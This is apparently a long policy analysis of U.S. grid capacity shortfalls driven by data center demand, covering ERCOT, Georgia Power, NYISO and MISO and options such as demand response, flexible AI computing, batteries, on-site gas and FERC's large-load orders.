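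Ascend Analytics, which sells forecasts to power developers and investors, found that more than 80% of the new large loads seeking connection will not have matching generation by 2030. *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth* (Wilden, 2026) attributes this to a shortage of gas turbines, years of development time and slow grid connections. Ascend forecasts a peak of 120 GW, 18 GW lower than ERCOT's, because it expects the lack of supply to limit demand.

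Whether the 80% figure implies severe shortages depends on how many requests are real. ERCOT had more than 450 GW of requests in June, including duplicates and projects that nobody will finish. If Ascend used a total that large, the remaining 20% could be as much as 90 GW, nearly twice the 48 GW of new large loads that ERCOT's reserve report expects by 2030. A large unmatched share mainly shows that most applicants will wait or give up.

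The list of planned plants supports Ascend's point about turbines. Among plants with signed agreements that are due by 2030, the Sierra Club's table lists 21.2 GW of batteries and 26.2 GW of solar, but only 4.6 GW of gas. Most of the new supply after sunset would therefore have to come from batteries, which need enough surplus power during the day to recharge. The Sierra Club opposes fossil fuels, but its table draws on ERCOT's queue.

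### Senate Bill 6

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025 to deal with large loads, which the law defines as customers of at least 75 MW. Before a utility studies a connection, the customer must pay a fee, show that it controls the site and disclose any similar request it has made elsewhere in Texas. The customer must also report its backup generators.

The law also lets ERCOT have large customers switch to backup generators or use less power in an emergency shortage, and it requires utilities to be able to cut off those that connect after 2025. FERC rejected similar terms in PJM, but it has little authority over ERCOT.

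These powers could greatly reduce the risk to everyone else. If ERCOT could switch off every new large load in its 2028 forecast, 111.4 GW of supply would have to cover only 88.7 GW of demand, a margin of 26%. The real benefit would be smaller, because some of those customers connected before the law's cutoff and others may run equipment that is hard to stop safely.

ERCOT is still preparing to use these powers. The first version of its control-room tool, due in late June 2026, covers only large loads that share a site with an existing power plant. The rules for registering other customers and measuring their response were unfinished.

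Large loads can also threaten the grid by disconnecting too fast. ERCOT identified four groups of large loads that, at full size, could together drop more than 3.2 GW after a network fault. Spare generating capacity doesn't prevent this. In July 2026 the commission approved a rule requiring large computing facilities to stay connected through such faults.

### Studying requests in batches

Until 2026, utilities and ERCOT studied large loads one at a time. A change in one project could make the study for its neighbor out of date, and planners had to start again. Under the new process, ERCOT studies many requests together and works out how much power the grid can deliver to each. It calls the first round Batch Zero and sorts requests into three groups:

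- Base loads are advanced projects with completed studies. They keep their full requested amount.
- Studied loads compete for what the grid can still serve, and ERCOT may give them only part of what they asked for.
- Excluded loads aren't far enough along and have to wait for a later batch.

Many projects that qualify as base loads because of their contracts must attest that they have a committed customer, a contractor and orders for equipment that takes at least 18 months to arrive. That attestation is much stronger evidence than an officer letter. ERCOT may also inspect sites that are due to start using power soon.

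In June, ERCOT expected a little over 100 GW to qualify as base or studied load. By 28 July, it had found about 205 GW eligible, more than twice the grid's record demand (ERCOT, 2026). Another 274 GW had no qualifying study. ERCOT had provisionally classed about 65 GW as base load and had not yet decided on another 25 GW.

The next reserve report could show worse margins than the last one, even with stricter rules, unless ERCOT disqualifies many projects or expects them to grow slowly. The 65 GW of base load is more than the 48 GW of large loads in the old forecast for 2030. The Sierra Club expects the new report to look better than the last one, since many loads will not win approval.

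Governor Greg Abbott paused the process in August so that ERCOT could audit the data centers seeking connection. In a presentation that month, ERCOT (2026) reported that it had paused approvals for large data centers and cryptocurrency mines to start drawing power. The pause affected 17 sites through the end of 2026. These sites had finished every other step and expected to draw 6.6 GW within five years. The research firm BNEF estimated the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data center load and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*).

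ERCOT planned to file its findings on 10 December and present them to the commission a week later. It had not changed the April 2027 deadline for the Batch Zero study but warned that the audit might affect that date. The paperwork may also cause delays, since only about 18% of the 290 technical models ERCOT had reviewed were acceptable on the first try.

### Outages or delayed connections

In Texas, ICF's claim is mainly about delayed connections. ERCOT can give a data center less power than it requested, defer it to a later batch, or cut power to some large customers in an emergency. With these measures, a shortage of capacity affects new customers before it causes outages for existing ones. But the delays since August are weak evidence for the claim, because they come from the governor's audit rather than a lack of power plants.

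Utility Dive's wording that ERCOT has no spare capacity beyond 2027 fits ERCOT's reserve report. But the report shows a shortage in 2028 only because it counts many customers who have not signed agreements. If those customers don't arrive, Texas may have a modest surplus, though probably not enough for a 15% reserve without new plants.

Outages remain possible if ERCOT connects customers faster than developers add supply that works after sunset. Cobler (2026), in *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years*, reported that the grid could falter as demand doubles by 2032. Outages would be most likely on a late summer evening or a winter morning when wind is weak, several large plants are out of service and the batteries are nearly empty. On the evening of 26 August 2026, wind was weak and several large plants were out of service, but the batteries were not nearly empty. The real-time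 price stayed below a sixth of its cap.

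## Testing the warning about the Southeast and New York

According to Utility Dive, ICF's analysts warned that the Southeast and New York could face limits like those in PJM and ERCOT within a few years. Georgia's largest utility is signing up customers faster than regulators approve new plants, whereas New York expects modest growth but depends on very old plants.

### How a regulated utility builds plants

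In most of the Southeast, a single company owns the power plants and lines in its territory and sells the electricity. No auction shows whether supply is short, so outsiders have to rely on what the utility files with state regulators. In Georgia the process has four steps:

1. Every three years, Georgia Power files a long-term plan with the Georgia Public Service Commission (PSC), with a demand forecast and the resources to meet it.
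2. It invites bids to supply the capacity it needs and chooses among them.
3. The PSC decides whether to certify the chosen projects as needed.
4. In a later rate case, the PSC decides how much customers pay for them, including a return on the money shareholders invested.

That return gives a utility a reason to prefer high forecasts, because the utility earns more when it builds more. Regulators have their best chance to catch an inflated forecast at certification, because once the state has declared a plant necessary, it is hard to make shareholders pay for it.

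### Georgia Power's contracts and capacity

In September 2025, Georgia Power (2025) forecast that demand would grow by 8,448 MW between the winters of 2025–26 and 2030–31, after allowing for the risk that some customers never arrive. It asked the PSC to certify about 9,900 MW of new capacity. The breakdown comes from Georgia Power's *Stipulated agreement reached to help keep electricity affordable*.

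| Resource | Capacity |
| --- | --- |
| Combined-cycle gas | more than 3,600 MW |
| Batteries | more than 3,000 MW |
| Solar with batteries | 350 MW |
| Power bought from other companies | more than 2,800 MW |

The PSC approved all of it after its staff and the company reached a settlement on 10 December 2025. The total is 17% above the forecast growth, but at PJM's 2028–29 ratings, the gas plants would count for only about 2,800 MW and the batteries for about 1,800 MW. Even with everything else counted in full, the package would provide about 7,900 MW, less than the forecast growth. Georgia's planners may use higher ratings, and the utility has other plants, but the approved capacity includes no obvious surplus.

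Contracts have since exceeded the recently approved capacity. In the spring of 2026, Georgia Power's parent, Southern Company, had 11 GW under contract with 28 large customers, according to Energy Central. By its second-quarter earnings call, the total was 17 GW, including a new 25-year contract to supply 3.2 GW to an OpenAI data center near Savannah from 2028. Southern's chief executive, Chris Womack, told investors that this contract "pushes us beyond our recently approved capacity by right around 1 GW", Utility Dive reported.

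So ICF's warning already fits Georgia Power fairly well, since a new gas plant probably couldn't open by 2028. However, the contract also lets Georgia Power cut deliveries to the site by up to 1 GW at peak, which would close the gap if Womack's figure doesn't already subtract that cut.

Georgia Power has asked to add another 2,000 to 6,000 MW. Blackridge Research's *Georgia Power Seeks PSC Approval for Up to 6,000 MW* reports that 32 large customers had committed to 15,600 MW and that 21 of their projects were under construction. "Committed" seems to be a looser category than "under contract", since Southern had only 11 GW under contract at about the same time across all its utilities, including Georgia Power. Still, construction on two-thirds of the projects is much better evidence than a list of requests. Data centers that Southern serves also used 42% more power in the first quarter of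 2026 than a year earlier. This doesn't prove that utilities in Florida or the Carolinas are equally short of capacity.

### Who pays if the data centers don't come

Georgia has moved some of the risk to the data centers. Rules the PSC adopted in 2025 require large customers to make financial commitments and show that they are ready to build, according to *Georgia Power files 2 gigawatts of new customer contracts*. OpenAI will also pay for all the infrastructure needed to serve its site, according to Fox 5 Atlanta's *Georgia Power approves OpenAI contract in Effingham County*.

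The December settlement protects other customers for a limited time. In its next rate case, Georgia Power must allocate enough of the cost to large customers to lower a typical household's bill by at least $8.50 a month from 2029 through 2031, according to Mondaq's *Georgia Public Service Commission approves Georgia Power's major generation expansion*. Georgia Power's *PSC approves savings for customers and energy demands* puts the benefit for all customers at $556 million a year or more.

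Over three years that comes to about $1.7 billion. At $2.5 billion per gigawatt, the new gas plants alone would cost about $9 billion, and they will run for decades after 2031. If data centers close or never open, their contracts and collateral will cover part of the remaining cost. The PSC would have to divide the rest between shareholders and other customers, and households could pay much of it.

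Outsiders can check only some of this. Georgia Power files quarterly reports on its large customers, but it blacked out the amount of new commitments for April in the public version of its *Quarterly Large Load Economic Development Report* (2026). Under an agreement with staff of the Georgia PSC, the company will also publish a summary of each data center contract and report twice a year on how those customers are performing.

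### New York's margins

ICF expects New York's electricity demand to grow by 14.3% from 2026 to 2035, or about 1.5% a year. Even so, on 18 November 2026 NYISO projected its first statewide shortfall, of about 225 MW in 2033 and 1,850 MW by 2036 (Walton, 2026, *New York state is short electric resources beginning 2033*).

The yearly figures below come from *2026 RNA*, the preliminary results that Popa and Burrell (2026) presented for NYISO in July. The final assessment kept the statewide shortfalls for 2033 and 2036. The margin is the amount of perfect capacity (capacity that never fails) that the state could lose and still meet the standard of 0.1 shortage days a year, or would need to add to meet it.

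| | 2027 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 | 2034 | 2036 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected days with a shortage | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.036 | 0.074 | 0.115 | 0.182 | 0.596 |
| Winter part | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.238 |
| Margin, MW | +1,900 | +1,975 | +1,200 | +350 | −225 | −725 | −1,850 |

By this measure, New York State has spare capacity until 2032, later than "a few years" suggests. But the surplus exists only because NYISO counts emergency measures, such as lowering voltage, drawing on operating reserves and importing power from neighbors. Before those measures are counted, the model shows about 3.5 shortage days in 2027 and more than 21 in 2036. Without emergency imports, New York would miss the standard every year.

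NYISO assumes that up to 1,500 MW of emergency imports could come from PJM, which is short of its required reserve from June 2027. PJM can still export on days when enough of its plants are running, but a heat wave or cold spell often hits both grids at once. NYISO allows for some of this risk by lowering the total emergency imports it assumes from 3,400 MW in 2027 to 2,500 MW in 2036.

The summer 2026 margin looks much thinner because it leaves out most of these measures. NYISO had 34,615 MW available for an expected peak of 31,578 MW and a required reserve of 2,620 MW, according to Oil & Energy's *New York electric grid faces narrow reliability margin heading into summer* (2026). That left 417 MW, compared with 2,227 MW several years earlier.

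### Old plants and new customers

Demand growth alone doesn't explain New York's shortfall. Popa and Burrell give the expected unserved energy both in megawatt-hours and as a share of total use. Together, these figures imply that NYISO expects electricity use to grow by about 1.4% a year from 2032 to 2036, close to ICF's rate.

Since 2019, New York has lost 4.4 GW of capacity to plant closures and added only 2.9 GW, according to NYISO's *Power Trends 2026* (2026). Many of the remaining fossil fuel plants are more than 50 years old, so for 2032 onward NYISO treats a plant as at risk once it is older than the age by which 95% of similar plants had retired.

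This assumption puts about 2,600 MW at risk by 2036, more than the 1,850 MW shortfall. If all of those plants kept running and counted for at least 71% of their capacity, the statewide shortfall would disappear. The largest one-year drop in the forecast margin, 850 MW, comes in 2032, the first year the assumption applies.

Few plants keep running past the age NYISO uses, so the assumption is reasonable, but it makes the new forecast hard to compare with the old one. In its 2024 assessment, NYISO expected statewide surplus capacity to be nearly gone by 2034 and New York City to be only 17 MW short in 2033, according to Post-Journal's *ISO projects statewide power shortfall for first time* (2026). Some of the worsening in the forecast since then comes from the change in method. RTO Insider's *NYISO Management Committee Passes Comprehensive Reliability Plan* (2026) reports that market participants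 and the independent market monitor were concerned about how NYISO structures its planning.

A few large customers account for much of the new demand. NYISO's forecast includes about 1,700 MW of data centers and 1,000 MW of factories by 2036, together almost 9% of the expected 2026 peak. Developers had requested more than 14,000 MW by September, so the forecast already assumes that most proposed projects will not be running by 2036 (*Upstate growth and winter fuel risks add urgency*, 2026). If all the new data centers could cut their demand at peak, the 2036 shortfall would fall from 1,850 MW to 850 MW (Headwaters Wire, *New York grid operator identifies statewide supply shortfall beginning in 2033*, 2026).

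### New York City's transmission limits and delayed projects

New York City reaches its limit before the rest of the state because its lines can bring in only so much power. NYISO checks whether those lines and the city's own plants could still meet peak demand if important equipment failed. The Lower Hudson Valley, just north of the city, has a related problem. Headwaters Wire gives the final results:

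| | Shortfall in 2032 | Shortfall in 2036 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York City | about 400 MW, for 7 hours | about 1,850 MW, for 15 hours |
| Lower Hudson Valley | about 130 MW | about 1,950 MW |

These shortfalls overlap with each other and with the statewide one, so adding them up would exaggerate the problem. Popa and Burrell estimate that 2,000 MW of perfect capacity in New York City would probably fix all three. New transmission lines alone might not fix them, because upstate plants may not have enough power to send, and most of the proposed large customers are also upstate.

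Until then the city depends on a few projects opening on time. Without them, it would fall 410 to 650 MW short in summer 2026 and 500 to 1,130 MW short in 2030, according to NYISO's *Short-Term Reliability Process Report* (2026). The largest, a 1,250 MW line from Quebec called the Champlain Hudson Power Express, was operating by June 2026. The 816 MW Empire Wind offshore project is due in July 2027, and Propel NY, a set of new transmission lines, in May 2030. Long Island will have less than 100 MW to spare until Propel NY opens.

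NYISO is also keeping old plants available. The Gowanus and Narrows plants, which float on barges off Brooklyn, were due to close under state pollution rules. NYISO has extended their permission to run until 1 May 2029, the latest date the rules allow, so they will not be available that summer.

In June, Bloomberg's *New York Just Got a Huge Influx of Clean Power* (2026) reported that NYISO expected New York City to fall short by 2029, even with the Quebec line. In the November assessment, which covers 2030 to 2036, the first shortfall comes in 2032. Either date fits ICF's warning for the city better than the statewide date does.

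### Gas supply in winter

New York's winter margin looks comfortable today. For winter 2025–26, NYISO had 29,893 MW available for an expected peak of 24,200 MW. That left a margin of 3,074 MW after the required reserve, assuming every plant with a firm fuel supply was available (Markham, 2025, in *Winter 2025-2026 Assessment & Winter Preparedness*).

A firm contract guarantees a customer space on a gas pipeline. Many power plants buy gas without one because it is cheaper. On the coldest days, heating customers with firm contracts can use the whole pipeline, leaving those plants with no gas just as electricity demand peaks. NYISO assumes that about 5,400 MW of gas plants will be unavailable at the winter peak for this reason. Its model also includes no winter power from the Quebec line. As more homes switch to electric heating, winter's share of the shortage risk rises from zero in 2032 to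 40% in 2036.

An earlier ICF study may have overestimated the gas supply. NYISO's *Winter Fuel Availability Constraints Modeling* (2026) found that on selected winter days, power plants burned only about half the maximum that the study estimated was available to them. Some plants may not have needed more gas, so this doesn't prove that ICF's estimate was twice too high. But NYISO concluded that the study missed practical limits, such as pipeline operators' restrictions on cold days, and recommended relying more on operating records.

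Plants that can burn oil reduce the risk until their stored oil runs out. During Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, snow covered solar panels, while onshore wind was generally strong but highly variable, according to the Regional Plan Association's *Reviewing NYISO's Power Trends Report*.

### What MISO's auction shows about such warnings

In its 2025 report, ICF also expected tight supply in MISO, but MISO's auction for June 2026 through May 2027 had enough capacity in every zone and season. Suppliers offered up to 4% more capacity than a year earlier, and new solar plants provided much of the increase. MISO also bought a record 9.1 GW of demand resources, mostly demand response. That is more than the 7.0 GW PJM bought in July, although MISO is the smaller grid.

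The summer price fell sharply, according to Developments Today's *More supply changed the price picture across much of MISO*.

| Summer price per MW-day | 2025–26 | 2026–27 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| North and Central regions | $666.50 | $424.30 |
| Arkansas and Mississippi | $666.50 | $384.10 |
| Louisiana and Texas | $666.50 | $412.10 |

High prices in MISO don't necessarily mean a shortage, because its demand curve, like PJM's, raises the price as the surplus shrinks. In the 2025–26 auction, the price was $666.50 even though MISO bought a summer reserve of 9.8%, above its initial target of 7.9% (MISO, 2025).

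The 2026–27 result shows that a region can avoid a shortage, at least for a year, despite a warning of tight supply. High prices may have helped by encouraging owners to offer more capacity and customers to sign up for demand response. ICF may also have underestimated the supply that was already coming, and one auction isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

MISO's auction is even less informative about later years. MISO published the results on 28 April, about five weeks before the delivery year began, whereas PJM held its July auction 23 months ahead. MISO's auction therefore tests whether existing plants and customers can cover the coming year. ReliabilityFirst still expects the region to fall short from 2030. In *MISO Status Update*, Shah (2026) also told Missouri regulators that MISO needs to add resources faster to support large loads. If MISO keeps its current schedule, it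 won't hold the auction for summer 2030 until that spring, too late to build a gas plant in response to a shortage.

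## Serving new demand before new plants arrive

A utility that is short of capacity for 2028 can no longer build a gas plant in time. It can still pay customers to use less at the peak, send more power through its existing lines, or connect new data centers on condition that they cut their use when supply is tight. Developers can also install their own batteries and generators. The assumed costs in the table are $250 per kilowatt-hour for batteries and $2.5 billion per gigawatt for gas plants.

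| Option | Time needed | Rough cost | Largest proven scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demand response and customer programs | months to a few years | $119,000 per MW a year at PJM's July price | 30–60 GW nationwide |
| Grid-enhancing technologies | often months | far below that of a new line | 2 GW in Britain |
| Data centers that cut their use | seconds to minutes, once connected | lost computing time | about 130 kW in published AI trials |
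| Batteries at the site | one to two years | $1 million per MW for four hours | more than 50 GW of similar batteries on the grid |
| Gas generation at the site | about three years for a large plant, less for small engines | $2.5 million per MW, plus fuel | single plants of 900 MW on the grid |

### Customer programs

Besides demand response, utilities offer efficiency programs, which lower customers' electricity use all year. Some also run virtual power plants, which coordinate thousands of home batteries, thermostats and car chargers.

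Batra and colleagues estimated that such programs, together with customers' own solar panels and batteries, could lower national peak demand by 10% in 2030, up from 8% in 2025. If the peak grows 14% from 760 GW, the reduction would rise from 61 GW to 87 GW. The extra 26 GW is larger than the cushion ICF expects in 2030, although ICF's peak forecast may already subtract some of it.

This advice matches what ICF sells, since utility programs are its largest energy business. Independent figures support ICF's starting point better than its growth forecast. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), a Duke University study, cites 33 GW of demand response in grid operators' programs and 31 GW in utilities' programs in 2023, with some overlap. The Climate Leadership Council's *Why is so much grid capacity going unrealized?* (2026) gives a federal estimate of 30 to 60 GW for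 demand response and virtual power plants, out of a technical potential of 174 GW.

Adding 26 GW in five years would require much faster growth than in recent years. Enrollment in demand response stalled in the mid-2010s, which Norris and colleagues attribute partly to low capacity prices and stricter market rules. Prices are now high, and MISO bought a record amount of demand response and similar resources in its latest auction. But PJM bought slightly less demand response in July than in December, even though the price was at its cap both times.

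Batra and colleagues also wrote that customer programs cost much less than new plants and power lines, citing a group that promotes energy efficiency. Millican, Arent and Sandalow (2026) reached a similar view in *Electricity Affordability and Load Growth*, a Columbia University paper written with funding from Google's philanthropic arm. The saving depends on the program. PJM, for example, pays demand response the same price per accredited megawatt as a power plant, so PJM's customers save only if the added supply lowers the price or prevents an outage.

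A program can also be available in the wrong season. Switching off air conditioners helps on a July evening, but winter accounts for 95% of the shortfall in PJM's simulations. Customers may also drop out if the utility calls on them too often.

### More power over existing lines

A power line heats up as it carries more electricity, and a hot line sags. Operators therefore limit how much a line carries, and they often set the limit by assuming weather that does little to cool it. Dynamic line rating uses measurements instead, so a line can carry more on a cool or windy day. Power flow controllers shift electricity from a crowded line to a parallel one with spare capacity. Utilities can also replace the wires on existing towers with advanced conductors, which carry nearly twice as much power.

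Millican and colleagues report that dynamic ratings cut congestion by up to 65% on the lines one Pennsylvania utility monitored, saving more than $50 million. In Britain, flow controllers freed 2 GW of capacity and saved customers £390 million over seven years. New conductors take months to install, while a new transmission line in the United States takes about ten years.

These technologies help only if another area has power to send. In the earlier example of two neighboring grids, doubling the 2 GW of transmission capacity between them would shrink the second grid's shortage from 3 GW to 1 GW, but the added capacity would not help if both grids were short on the same evening. Dynamic ratings also provide the least extra capacity on hot, still days, when demand is often highest.

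ICF has less at stake in this advice, because the utility programs that earn most of its energy revenue don't include line equipment. The British and Pennsylvania results support the claim that such equipment works quickly, but they measure how much power the lines can carry, so they can't be added to accredited capacity. The same caution applies to the Climate Leadership Council's total of 522 GW of untapped capacity, which combines line upgrades with virtual power plants and improvements to existing plants. The council warns that these categories overlap.

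Utilities earn a return on what they build, typically 9% to 10% according to Millican and colleagues, so they have a reason to neglect both customer programs and line equipment. A cheap device that replaces an expensive line reduces the utility's profit.

### The Duke study of brief curtailment

Norris and colleagues asked how much new load the existing system could serve if that load could cut its use during the busiest hours. They used hourly demand from 2016 through 2024 for 22 grid areas that together account for 95% of national peak demand. For each area, they took the highest summer and winter demand in those years as the most the grid could serve. They then added a constant new load to every hour and counted the energy above that limit:

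cut in each hour = existing demand + new load − seasonal limit (or zero, if that is negative)

curtailment rate = all cuts in a year ÷ (new load × 8,760 hours)

Suppose that in one year, demand on the invented grid reaches the 10 GW limit in one hour, 9.8 GW in another and 9.6 GW in a third, and stays below 9.5 GW otherwise. A new 0.5 GW data center would have to cut its use by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 GW in those hours, a total of 0.9 GWh, or about 0.02% of what it could use in the year. Norris and colleagues increased the new load until this percentage, averaged over the nine years, reached a chosen value.

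| Curtailment rate | 0.25% | 0.5% | 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New load, all 22 areas | 76 GW | 98 GW | 126 GW |
| – PJM | 13.3 GW | 17.8 GW | 23.6 GW |
| – ERCOT | 6.5 GW | 10.0 GW | 14.7 GW |
| – Southern Company | 6.4 GW | 7.7 GW | 9.3 GW |
| – New York | 3.2 GW | 4.0 GW | 4.8 GW |
| Hours a year with any cut | 85 | 177 | 366 |
| Average length of a cut | 1.7 hours | 2.1 hours | 2.5 hours |

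Even the 76 GW is more than the 66 GW of data center growth estimated earlier from ICF's forecast. But PJM (2026) expects up to 30 GW of additional large computing loads by 2030, and the Duke result for PJM at 0.5% would cover only about 60% of that.

The study leaves out transmission limits and the time plants need to start and stop, and Norris and colleagues warn that its results are not an accurate estimate of the load a grid can add. Other choices make the results too low, such as leaving out the reserve that planners hold above the highest past demand.

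A more serious problem is that the study's cuts fall in the hours of highest demand, which are no longer always the hours with the greatest risk of a shortage. In Texas, a data center following the study's rule would cut its use on a sunny afternoon and return to full power after sunset, when the risk is greater. In PJM, simulated winter shortages last four hours on average, about twice as long as the study's average cut at the 0.5% rate. Grid operators could base the cuts on expected shortages instead, but that would change how much new load the grid could serve.

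The headroom also gets used up. Since the period the study covers, demand in Texas and PJM has set records and plants have closed. New plants have opened too, so only a new calculation could show how much of the 98 GW remains.

### A 500 MW data center that cuts 0.5% of its use

A 500 MW data center could use at most 4.38 TWh a year. If it gave up 0.5% of that, the effects would be as follows, assuming the invented grid's 15% reserve.

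| Quantity | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Energy lost | 21,900 MWh a year |
| Equivalent time fully switched off | 43.8 hours |
| Average cut if spread over 177 hours | 124 MW, or 25% |
| Capacity saved if the site can cut all 500 MW at the worst hour | 575 MW |
| Capacity saved if it can cut only 40% | 230 MW |
| Capacity saved if it can cut only 25% | 144 MW |

Replacing the full 575 MW with combined-cycle gas would take about 740 MW of installed capacity at PJM's 78% rating and cost roughly $1.8 billion.

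The average cut of 25% makes the task look easier than it is. If the site followed the Duke study's average pattern, the 177 hours would divide as follows:

| Size of the cut | Hours a year |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10% | 52 |
| 10% to 25% | 54 |
| 25% to 50% | 49 |
| More than 50% | 22 |

In any hour when existing demand is at the limit, the new load has to drop to zero. Those few hours determine how much capacity the grid saves, so a site that can never cut more than 25% saves only a quarter of the 575 MW, however often it cuts back.

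Losing some computing costs the owner less than waiting for a connection. Suppose the buildings and chips cost $20 billion and last five years. Losing 0.5% of their output would waste about $20 million a year. Developers in some regions wait as long as seven years to connect a large site, according to *Large Load Reform*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. Opening one year earlier would add as much computing time as these cuts would remove in 200 years.

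Data centers have rarely taken part in demand response so far. Norris and colleagues explain that data centers' contracts promise customers uninterrupted service, that several tenants may share one building, and that the payments for taking part have been small. A faster grid connection is worth much more to data centers than those payments.

### Trials with AI computers

Software can lower a data center's power use by pausing jobs that can wait, slowing the chips or moving work to another site. The startup Emerald AI and its partners tested this on 256 Nvidia chips in Phoenix in 2025. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025) reports that the cluster cut its power use by 25% for three hours while meeting its quality-of-service targets, and avoided a rebound afterward.

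The results published in 2026 show faster and deeper cuts. National Grid, which runs the transmission network in England and Wales, tested Emerald AI's software on 96 newer Nvidia chips in London for five days in December 2025. The partners sent more than 200 simulated grid events to the site. In several tests, the site cut its power use by more than a third in under a minute, and the largest cut was 40%, while critical work continued. In one simulated emergency, it cut its power use by 30% in 30 seconds, Adshead reported in Computer Weekly.

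The site also sustained a longer but much smaller cut of 10% for up to ten hours, according to Engadget's *AI data centers could reduce power draw on demand, study says*. A 500 MW site that did the same through a long winter shortage would free 50 MW.

*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026), a paper from Emerald AI, Nvidia, Oracle and others, describes fast and sustained cuts in power use on a 130 kW cluster. The grid events in London were simulated, and the 500 MW site in the example is about 3,800 times larger than the cluster. Emerald AI sells the software and Nvidia sells the chips, so both benefit from good results.

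The mix of work could also change the result. Data centers can often postpone training an AI model, but people using a finished model expect an immediate answer. Norris and colleagues cite estimates that answering users takes about 60% of a model's yearly energy and training about 30%. As more people use AI, a smaller share of the work may be easy to postpone.

Planners need to know that a site will cut its demand every time it is asked before they can lower their peak forecast. *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026), by the utility industry's research institute, EPRI, and its London partners, says flexible demand must be "repeatable, enforceable, and verifiable". EPRI has also proposed describing each site by how much notice it needs, how deep and long its cuts can be, and how often it can make them. A contract based on those measures would let a planner count a 10% cut for ten hours differently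 from a 40% cut for a few minutes.

### Backup generators and the July disturbance

Most large data centers already have backup generators, often diesel, so they can disconnect from the grid and keep running. On 22 July 2026, nearly 3.9 GW of data centers in PJM switched to their own generators after a routine fault on a transmission line. PJM called it the largest such transfer in its history and a serious threat to the grid, because demand fell too suddenly for power plants to adjust.

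The same event shows how much on-site power already exists. If those data centers had switched to on-site power gradually at PJM's request, they would have freed capacity equal to 57% of the shortfall in the July capacity auction. However, pollution rules limit how often diesel generators may run, and their fuel eventually runs out.

PJM has proposed requiring computing sites of 50 MW or more to stay connected through ordinary faults. The rules would take effect on 16 January 2027, and existing sites would have a year to comply. They would prevent sudden disconnections but would not give PJM a new right to order planned ones.

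### Batteries at the site

A battery lets a data center draw less from the grid without slowing its computers. To replace all 500 MW for four hours, the example site would need 2,000 MWh of storage, which would cost $500 million at the assumed price. If software could cut the load by 25% for those four hours, the site would need only 1,500 MWh, which would cost $375 million. Either amount is small compared with the cost of a $20 billion data center.

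Batteries are fast to build, produce no exhaust and can smooth the rapid power swings of AI training. But they run out in long shortages. At PJM's 59% rating for four-hour batteries, a 500 MW battery would count for only 295 MW. To offset its full demand, the site would need longer-lasting storage, deeper computing cuts or a generator.

### Gas generation at the site

Some developers build their own gas plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Some of them use the generators as the main supply until the utility can connect the site, then keep them as backup. Norris and colleagues cite Enchanted Rock, an energy company that sells this arrangement.

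Wilden reported Bank of America's July estimate that data center demand through 2030 will exceed utilities' planned additions by more than 100 GW, which suggests a very large market for on-site power. That gap is larger than all the data center growth in utilities' own forecasts, which is about 90 GW over roughly the same period, so the bank must expect much more demand than utilities do or count few of the plants that others plan to build. Independent companies build many of the new plants in PJM and Texas, and a count of utilities' plans could miss them.

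Developers also could not easily supply the 100 GW with gas, because on-site plants would compete for some of the same scarce turbines as the 77 GW of gas plants that ICF expects on the grid. Wood Mackenzie found that a third of planned data center capacity includes its own generation, which suggests a smaller figure: 22 GW, if the same share applies to the 66 GW of growth estimated from ICF's forecast. If ICF counted all 22 GW as demand on the grid, moving it off the grid would more than double the 2030 cushion.

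On-site power usually costs more than a grid connection because the site needs its own backup capacity. A data center that needs 500 MW might install twelve 50 MW generators so it can keep running with one under repair and another broken. At $2.5 billion per gigawatt, those 600 MW would cost $1.5 billion before fuel. A site can save money by relying on the grid when its generators fail, but then grid planners have to keep capacity available for it.

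Emissions depend on the equipment. Small turbines that don't reuse their waste heat typically burn about 45% more gas per megawatt-hour than a combined-cycle plant. At an 80% load factor, the 500 MW site would use 3.5 TWh a year and emit roughly 1.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide with such turbines, compared with 1.2 million tonnes from a combined-cycle plant. The site would also emit nitrogen oxides that its neighbors would breathe, so the developer needs an air permit, and getting one can use up some of the time saved.

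Gas supply is another constraint. Running 100 GW of those small turbines at an 80% load factor would take about 18 billion cubic feet of gas a day, roughly a sixth of US production. Pipelines to particular sites could fill up long before the country ran short of gas. Without a firm contract, an on-site plant could lose its fuel on the coldest days, when the grid is also least able to replace its power.

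### FERC's orders on large loads

Many of these options depend on rules that let a flexible customer connect sooner than one that needs full power at all hours. In October 2025 the Secretary of Energy directed FERC to consider such rules for loads above 20 MW, including faster studies for customers willing to cut their use. In December FERC told PJM to write rules for data centers that share a site with a power plant, and in January 2026 it approved a fast process for large loads in SPP, according to FERC's *Order Regarding Intent to Act* (2026).

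On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered all six grid operators under its authority to justify their rules for large loads or propose new ones. It asked them to speed up studies, stop costs from shifting between transmission customers, accommodate on-site generation, offer new services for flexible loads, and study large loads together with nearby power plants. RMI's *Understanding FERC’s Large Load Orders*, by a nonprofit that promotes clean energy, describes three services that FERC wants customers to be able to choose from:

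- **Interim service** lets a site connect before the necessary line upgrades are finished, on condition that it cuts its use when lines are full. It becomes ordinary service after the upgrades.
- **Non-firm service** permanently allows the grid operator to cut the site's supply before that of customers with firm service.
- **Firm service for part of the load** guarantees a fixed amount. The site covers the rest with its own generation or with non-firm service.

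With the third service, the 500 MW site could buy 300 MW of firm supply and cover the other 200 MW itself during critical hours. These services deal mainly with crowded lines, though. They reduce the need for power plants only if planners subtract the flexible demand from the peak they must cover.

FERC proposed completing studies of large loads in 60 to 90 days. It also suggested deposits to discourage duplicate requests, and financial security so that other transmission customers don't pay for upgrades if a data center never opens. It left retail rates and the approval of power plants to the states. Sorg and Paullin (2026) reported in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that this didn't go as far as the Trump administration wanted.

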